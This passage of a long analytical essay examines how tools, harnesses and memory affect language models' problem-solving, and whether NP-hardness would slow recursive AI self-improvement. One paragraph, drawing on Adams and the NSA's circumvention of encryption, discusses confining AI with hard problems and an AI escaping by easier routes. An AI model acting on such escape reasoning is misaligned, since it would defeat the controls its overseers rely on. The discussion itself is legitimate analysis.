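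In contrast, *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* found that most models gave the same answer before and after a formula was translated into vertex cover for more than 80 per cent of formulas. Models may therefore apply the same rule to both versions of a problem, even if the rule is unreliable. Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones can probably solve larger instances.

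### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on four puzzles. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on the hardest.

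Apple's puzzle results are not evidence about NP-hardness. The Towers of Hanoi takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n discs, but a short rule gives every move. Checker jumping, in which two colours of pieces change places along a row, also has a simple rule. The river-crossing puzzle has few essentially different positions, because its pairs of people are interchangeable. Only Blocks World, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, becomes NP-hard when the task is to find the shortest plan for any given arrangement. However, Apple's arrangements followed a regular pattern, and finding a plan of any length is always easy.

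*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Alex Lawsen with most of the writing by Claude Opus, made two main objections. The first was that some answers were too long. The Towers of Hanoi with 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, which at ten tokens a move is over 300,000 tokens, far more than the models could write. The second was that some river-crossing puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the rules make it impossible to get everyone across, but Apple had still marked models wrong for not solving these puzzles.

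Lawsen later said that he had written the comment as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but its point about unsolvable puzzles is correct. Its point about length explains only part of the result. The models were already failing at around ten discs, and a ten-disc puzzle takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, which is well within their limits. Small errors are a more likely explanation for those failures, as they are for long sums. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time finishes ten discs without an error only 36 per cent of the time.

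Lawsen also asked models to write a program that prints the moves for the Towers of Hanoi with 15 discs, and they did so easily. This test separates knowing the method from carrying out thousands of moves, which is the part a tool helps with. But the puzzle is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have remembered the program.

### The same model with and without tools

Testing the same model with and without tools is the most direct way to measure what they add. In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects, and 45.8 per cent when it could search the web and run code. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 40 per cent on the same exam without tools and 53 per cent with them.

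These gains come from both web search, which supplies facts, and code, which supplies accurate calculation. On a 2025 mathematics competition for American school students, Gemini 3 Pro scored 95 per cent without tools and 100 per cent with code, though the first score left little room for improvement.

Solvers can make a larger difference to logic problems. In 2023 Liangming Pan and colleagues had models translate such problems into formal language and pass them to a suitable solver. On average, this improved performance by 39 per cent compared with asking the model directly, and by 18 per cent compared with letting it reason in text. The gain is small on tests where the model already solves nearly every question, but a model that has to schedule thousands of jobs may be almost useless without a solver.

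### When the gain comes from memory

A much larger difference appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. This difference did not come from added solvers.

The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. This gap therefore reflects how the two harnesses manage context, the text and reasoning that a model can draw on.

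| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

As The Next Web reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter also used 49 per cent fewer tokens on the combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved.

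OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages instead of dropping them raised the score to 38.3 per cent.

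Merrill and Sabharwal's proof suggests why memory matters. Their transformer can imitate a computer because it can reread everything it has written. A harness that deletes a model's earlier reasoning removes part of that memory, so the model has to work out the game again.

The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source harness, claim an even larger gain for Claude Opus 5, from an official score of 30.16 per cent to 99.95 per cent with their harness. This is weaker evidence about memory than OpenAI's experiment, because they were testing their own product and a harness can help in several ways.

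Memory helps with nearly any long task and, unlike a route planner or SAT solver, contains no method for a particular problem. So although the ARC-AGI-3 results show that a model's generality depends on the system around it, they give little support to the idea that this generality comes from a collection of specialised tools.

### Choosing among many tools

A model with more tools can solve more kinds of problem, but it also has more ways to choose the wrong one. Tools with similar names are easy to confuse, and their descriptions take up context that the model needs for the task.

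In 2025 Tiantian Gan and Qiyao Sun tested how well a model chooses the right tool from a large collection. It chose correctly about 14 per cent of the time when it read all the tool descriptions, and 43 per cent of the time when a search program first narrowed the list to tools that seemed relevant.

Later that year, Anthropic reported smaller gains with better models. On tests with large tool libraries, letting the model search for tools instead of reading every description raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49 to 74 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5's from 79.5 to 88.1 per cent. The newer model was also more accurate without search. Choosing the right tool therefore depends partly on the model and partly on how the harness presents the choices.

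Choosing among tools is a broader version of the algorithm selection problem. SATzilla learns from recorded running times, but a language model often has to choose a tool it has never used, based on a short description written by someone else.

### Making the tools a model lacks

A model can sometimes write the tool it needs. In 2023 Tianle Cai and colleagues had GPT-4 use a few examples to write a small program for each of several kinds of problem, then gave the programs to the cheaper GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's accuracy at finding a meeting time that everyone could attend rose from about 19 per cent to 100 per cent. GPT-4 had to work out how to solve each kind of problem only once, because GPT-3.5 could reuse the program.

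More recent models write much larger tools. One coding agent, for example, wrote SAT solvers for 189 families of formulas. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model run its own code. For each game, Astra wrote programs to read the board, predict what would happen and search for a plan. In a maze game, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for guards on patrol. A fourth program compared Astra's predictions with what happened.

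Nobody could have supplied these tools in advance without knowing the games' rules. Astra had to discover the rules before it could write a program that used them. Even in the Standard harness, where it could not run its own code, it invented a compact notation for objects' positions and its planned moves.

An AI system that can build a specialised tool for a new problem still relies heavily on methods that people have already discovered. The agent that wrote the 189 solvers mostly combined published algorithms, and a maze program can use textbook search techniques.

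### Does generality lie in the tools or in their use?

The strongest argument that generality comes from the tools is that they often do what a model cannot do reliably. In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models cannot plan by themselves, but can suggest plans for other programs to check. GPT-4 alone solved about a third of their Blocks World problems. It solved 82 per cent when a program checked its plans, reported the errors and let it try again up to 15 times.

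But the same experiment shows how much depends on the model. When the researchers disguised Blocks World by giving the objects and actions unfamiliar names, GPT-4 solved only about 10 per cent of the problems, even with the checker's help. The checker ignores what the names mean, so it worked equally well on both versions, but GPT-4 had become worse at suggesting plans.

Voyager, a 2023 system that used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, wrote programs for skills such as mining and stored them in a library. Guanzhi Wang and colleagues then gave it four new tasks in a new world. Voyager completed all four in every attempt. Without the library, it still succeeded in nearly every attempt. AutoGPT, another system that used GPT-4, completed none of the tasks without Voyager's library and only some with it. The library helped both systems, but the way Voyager set goals, tested its programs and corrected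 them mattered more.

A SAT solver can in principle solve any problem in NP, but nobody considers it generally intelligent, because people have to recognise each problem and translate it into a formula. When a language model does this work instead, much of the system's generality comes from the model, while the solver adds speed and accuracy.

An AI system that chooses among solvers fits the toolbox view almost by definition, while one that writes its own solvers fits the idea of a general learner that produces specialised methods. In either case, the model itself could be using one general method or many learned tricks to choose or write the solvers.

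Tool making also works best where a program can test the result, as it can with a SAT solver's answers. In a game, a model can see at once whether its prediction was wrong, so it can keep correcting its code. A program for running a school can't be tested this way, because it might satisfy every condition the model wrote down and still produce a timetable that teachers and pupils hate.

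## Do hard problems limit how fast AI could improve?

An AI system that can write its own tools might also help to write its successor. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Critics have replied that designing computers and programs involves NP-hard problems, so each improvement would be harder to find than the last. NP-hardness does limit some improvements, but it is not enough to predict how fast AI will improve, because it does not measure how close existing solutions are to the best possible or how much a slightly better solution is worth.

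### The argument from NP-hardness

In the early 2010s a commenter on LessWrong argued that NP-hard problems would slow down an AI that tried to improve itself. The commenter's examples included managing a computer's memory and designing its circuits.

A processor has a small number of very fast storage slots. A program may have hundreds of temporary values, and two values that it needs at the same time cannot share a slot. If each value is a vertex, and an edge joins any two values that cannot share, assigning slots means colouring the graph with one colour per slot. Chip designers face a similar difficulty when they arrange components to keep the wires short.

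The commenter added that some common tasks, such as finding the largest number that divides two others, already have nearly optimal algorithms. An AI might therefore run out of ways to improve its software and need better hardware, which would bring it back to the problem of designing circuits.

More computing power would not help much if the computation needed to solve a problem doubled with each added element, as with Held and Karp's method for the travelling salesman problem. Each thousandfold increase in power would then allow only about ten more elements. The gain is much larger when the computation needed grows more slowly. The table shows the gain for a computer that could previously handle 60 elements.

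| How the cost grows | Elements it can handle with 1,000 times the power |
|---|---|
| Doubles with each element | 70 |
| Doubles with every 20 elements | About 260 |
| As the cube of the number of elements | 600 |
| As the square of the number of elements | About 1,900 |

Better algorithms can slow the growth in computing time as problems get larger. In 1977 the inventors of the RSA cipher challenged the public to factor a 129-digit number, which one of them estimated would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored it in 1994, largely because mathematicians had found faster methods. Nobody has shown that factoring is NP-hard, so this does not contradict the theory, but it shows that estimates based on existing algorithms can be very misleading.

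AI training has also become much faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. The algorithms that matter most for AI were evidently far from their limits when the commenter was writing.

### Naam's version

In two blog posts, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued more broadly that designing intelligence might be like computational chemistry, which is still hard although computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s. If the difficulty of designing intelligence grew as the square of the intelligence required, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

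The 70 per cent seems to come from the square root of 2, which is about 1.4, or 70 per cent of 2. But that calculation assumes that a mind of level 1 can design only another mind of level 1, whereas the team in the example designed one of level 2. The essayist Gwern Branwen made the simpler objection in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that an AI can copy itself with very little effort, which gives it a successor 100 per cent as intelligent.

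Naam's second post used a more consistent model, in which a mind of level 1 can design one of level 2. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its level, and each generation has the same amount of time, the next three levels are about 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and no later level passes 4. Naam concluded that almost any difficulty that grows faster than intelligence rules out a runaway.

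This ceiling appears only if each generation starts from nothing. Suppose instead that each generation builds on the last, that reaching level n takes n² units of work in total, and that a system at level n does n units a year. Going from level 2 to level 3 takes 5 units, or about two years. Going from 10 to 11 takes 21 units, which is also about two years, so intelligence rises steadily with no limit. If the total work instead doubles with each level, going from 10 to 11 takes nearly a century.

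The result therefore depends on how the difficulty grows. We can't learn this from complexity theory, because nobody has defined "designing intelligence" as a problem in which the instance size is a mind's level of intelligence.

### Gwern's replies

Gwern breaks the argument from complexity into steps and considers each one false or doubtful. The argument is that most important tasks are NP-hard or worse, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals. The agent therefore earns only slightly larger rewards, which have only small effects in the long run.

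Many hardness results concern the worst case, and practical instances are often much easier. One of Gwern's examples is a satellite planning problem that had about 20 million variables and 70 million clauses when translated into SAT. In 2012 a planner solved it in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, without reversing a single guess. This is a strong reply for engineering problems like memory allocation, which usually have plenty of structure, but it fails for problems deliberately made hard, such as breaking a good cipher.

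Exact answers are often unnecessary too, so AI systems can do useful work on NP-hard problems by finding good approximations. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible. But even a perfect solver could shorten that tour by less than 0.05 per cent, so good approximations can also leave little for a more intelligent system to gain.

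Complexity theory also ignores constant factors. Of two programs whose running times grow at the same rate, one can run thousands of times faster because of better code or specialised chips. Gwern argues that a faster agent might handle instances twice or ten times as large. This holds for the lower rows of the table above. But if the computation required doubles with each added element, going from 60 elements to 120 takes 2⁶⁰ times as much, so this reply is weakest against the problems the original argument was about.

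An agent can sometimes avoid a hard problem by changing it. A warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow lines painted on the floor. An AI designing a chip could choose a regular layout that is easy to optimise, even if a messier one would be slightly better. This works well wherever the designer controls the specification, but someone trying to read another person's encrypted messages can't choose an easier cipher.

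Gwern's last reply is that small advantages can bring large rewards, for example when a contest is repeated. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating of about 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, peaked at 2882. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94 per cent in a single game. If that is its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time.

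This is a good reason to take a small lead seriously, but it does not show that AI would improve quickly. A company whose AI is slightly better might win most of its industry's customers and still find its next improvement just as hard to make. The extra income would speed up progress only if the company could turn it into better AI.

### How much evidence is hardness?

Some people draw a stronger conclusion from replies like Gwern's. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a LessWrong post, claims that complexity theory "does not say anything practical" about the limits of AI or human abilities. It suggests that someone who had never seen a modern processor might think designing one would take an impossible amount of trial and error, yet people design them. A superintelligence might also be dangerous even if it couldn't find the key to someone's digital wallet.

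In a LessWrong discussion of Gwern's essay, another writer said that a problem's complexity class is almost no evidence about whether AI can solve it. A commenter replied that knowing the time needed to sort a list grows only slightly faster than its length is good evidence that sorting is easy. Likewise, knowing that no fast method exists for simulating quantum systems on ordinary computers would be good evidence that simulating them is hard. The writer withdrew the strong claim and defended a weaker one. The commenter seems right, especially when the hardness result covers approximate answers to typical instances.

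Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, goes much further in the other direction. Keith Adams, a software engineer who helped set up Facebook's AI research laboratory, argues that "intelligence", unlike hardness, has no definition that would let anyone prove theorems about its limits. Theorems about hardness apply to every program, however clever. He therefore thinks debates about powerful AI should start from hard problems, which engineers could also use to confine AI systems, as cryptographers use them to keep messages secret.

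Researchers including Hutter and Hernández-Orallo have proposed formal definitions of intelligence and proved theorems about them. Adams could fairly answer that none of these definitions is generally accepted, and that some depend heavily on the choice of programming language.

A bigger objection is that hard problems are hard for people as well as for AI. Gwern quotes Scott Aaronson's point that if P and NP differ, this would probably limit human brains as much as computers. To outdo people, an AI would need only heuristics that are better than theirs, even if imperfect.

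Cryptography also shows how attackers can avoid a hard problem. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 described how the US National Security Agency (NSA) got around encryption by tapping cables, planting faulty hardware and obtaining keys. Similarly, hard problems would confine an AI only if the AI had no easier way to escape.

### Protein folding

Naam used protein folding as an example of an exponentially difficult problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the sequence. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program, now does this very well for many proteins. Some writers conclude from this that AI has overcome an NP-hard problem.

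The best-known hardness proofs concern a simplified model of protein folding. Each amino acid is a bead that either avoids water (H) or does not (P), and the chain lies on a grid. A fold scores a point for each pair of H beads that are neighbours on the grid but not along the chain. The chain H–P–P–H scores 0 in a straight line and 1 when bent into a square, which puts its two H beads side by side. A chain of 100 beads has more than 10⁶⁰ possible folds on a cubic grid. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that deciding whether any fold on a cubic grid reaches a given score is NP-complete, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a flat grid.

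AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without solving this problem. Its neural network learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined by experiment, and it uses clues from related proteins in other species. For example, if two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein. In a 2020 competition, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of experiments.

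Natural proteins are also special cases. Most have to fold quickly and reliably to be useful, so evolution tends to remove sequences that do not. A sequence designed to encode a difficult puzzle would probably not fold into its lowest-energy shape in a living cell either. AlphaFold tends to be less accurate on proteins with few known relatives, and many proteins contain stretches with no fixed shape for it to predict.

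Protein folding therefore only partly supports each side. AlphaFold is no evidence that AI can solve NP-hard problems in the worst case. But the hardness proofs were a poor guide to whether AI could predict the structures of the proteins biologists care about. AlphaFold's success also depended on decades of laboratory work, which no improvement in reasoning could have replaced quickly.

### What AlphaEvolve has gained

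AlphaEvolve is a more direct test of the argument because Google uses it on its own computers and chips. According to Google Cloud, language models change a program, an automatic test scores each version, and an evolutionary algorithm selects which versions to develop further.

One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to devise a method for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Each job needs some processor time and some memory, and a machine that runs out of memory may still have idle processors. Packing jobs onto as few machines as possible is NP-hard. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve's method recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources on average. That would be equivalent to 7,000 machines in a fleet of a million, but it is far too little to cause an intelligence explosion.

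Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had also sped up an important calculation in Gemini by 23 per cent, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the calculation took up only about 5 per cent of the training time, so making it instantaneous would have saved no more than that. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 per cent.

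Some later gains were larger. Google DeepMind's update *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system improved a logistics firm's delivery routes by 10.4 per cent, saving more than 15,000 kilometres a year. The system also found better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory, in two days instead of months. The company reported all these figures itself, and companies are likely to publicise their best results.

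The scheduling gain fits the prediction of diminishing returns, but it does not show that NP-hardness caused them. Google's engineers had already worked on the problem, and it is unclear how close the new method is to the best possible. The 10.4 per cent gain in routing shows that human solutions to NP-hard problems can sometimes be improved considerably.

### What the two views predict

The two views of general intelligence seem to imply different speeds of progress. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* predicts that AI could improve much faster if the compact hypothesis is true. Improving the single method would improve predictions in medicine, engineering and finance at once, and would also make AI better at AI research. If the ensemble hypothesis is true, each field needs its own improvements, which do little for other fields.

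The essay adds that returns within a single field often diminish steeply. Suppose an insurer predicts 90 per cent of claims correctly. Raising this to 99 per cent removes nine errors per hundred claims. Raising it again to 99.9 per cent removes less than one more, although it may be just as hard. The author argues that in an ensemble world, strongly superhuman AI might be possible but never worth the cost. The author makes an exception for contests in which the winner takes most of the reward, and is not confident in the analysis.

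However, needing many separate improvements does not necessarily make progress slow. If 100 fields each need a new method, 100 copies of an AI system can work on them at the same time. The SAT solvers that the coding agent wrote for 189 families of formulas cost an average of $37 each. When specialised methods are that cheap to build, an ensemble can improve quickly, at least in fields where a program can check the results.

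A similar disagreement ran through a 2008 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depends on a few deep insights, and that a small team that found them might build an AI that could improve itself and overtake the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson thought that a powerful AI would need a large number of separate pieces of knowledge and skill. He thought no single team could produce them all, so he expected progress to be spread across many organisations that trade with and copy each other.

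*10 quick takes about AGI* cites Yudkowsky's later claim that events had favoured his side even more than he expected. Language models acquired some ability to reason from a fairly simple training method applied on a large scale, without anyone programming it in. This is good evidence that engineers don't have to assemble intelligence piece by piece.

But that simple method worked only because it had an enormous amount of human writing to learn from, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's argument that most progress in AI algorithms is really progress in data, such as better filtering of training text. The most capable models have come from companies with vast computing resources, not from a small team with one decisive insight. Yudkowsky was therefore closer to right about how simple the learning method could be, and Hanson about how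 much it would have to learn.

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a version of the toolbox view that does not predict slow progress. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some of these services would develop new services. AI research could then speed up as researchers automated more of it, without any single agent rewriting itself.

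AlphaEvolve fits this description well, because people give it a task and a test, and it returns a program. Drexler's proposal fits the rest of the industry less well. Companies now use the same language model for translation, programming and legal work, with different instructions and tools, instead of training a separate system for each. General models can still act as services, but most of the ability is in the shared model.

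### How strong are the feedback loops?

Economists can estimate diminishing returns without knowing whether NP-hard problems cause them. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their simplest usable model, it happens when

r × e × c > 1,

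where r measures how much research effort improves algorithms, e how much better AI increases research effort, and c how much better algorithms improve AI. If any of the three is too small, each round of improvement leads to a smaller one.

Algorithms and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so the researchers set r at 1. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and get a c of about 6.5. The condition then requires e above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

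To estimate the actual gain, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Early studies found that AI gave engineers no clear benefit, while staff at Anthropic later estimated that it had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well below the threshold, which would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

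The fourfold figure is self-reported, and the researchers think it is very likely too high. Technical workers in a separate survey estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 per cent per point. Programming is also only part of AI research, so overall research productivity probably rose by less than engineers' productivity.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still grew threefold, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of the actual gain. In a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, two of the economists described their figures as "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also believe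 the gain per point has been increasing.

AI companies' self-reported figures also suggest that the feedback is strengthening. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic says that Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before it released a preview of its coding agent. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Eight times as much code need not mean eight times as much progress, especially if some of it is longer than necessary or serves minor projects.

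Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows how much the company values the work, but not how much the work improves its models.

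Experiments may limit the speed of AI progress more than thinking does. AI researchers learn a great deal by training models and seeing what happens, and an AI that thought of a new experiment every second would still have to wait for computers to run it. By one estimate, about 90 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work besides the final training of its models. One LessWrong commenter in the early 2010s reasoned that the field of AI was only about half a million hours old, so machines that thought a million times faster than people might match its progress within hours or weeks. This reasoning leaves out the time needed to run experiments.

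Money could loosen this limit, because better AI brings in more revenue, which can pay for more computers. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include this loop in their model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely, but in the model modest automation elsewhere can greatly strengthen the effect of automating software research. The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated and does not show how soon that will happen.

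Cunningham and colleagues also consider the possibility that AI's abilities are largely separate, as the toolbox view suggests. AI might then get better rapidly at mathematics, coding and improving algorithms, where a program can quickly check the results, but only slowly at managing people or judging which research is worth doing. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. But it might not stay narrow. An AI that was good only at improving algorithms could still discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in every field where data is scarce.
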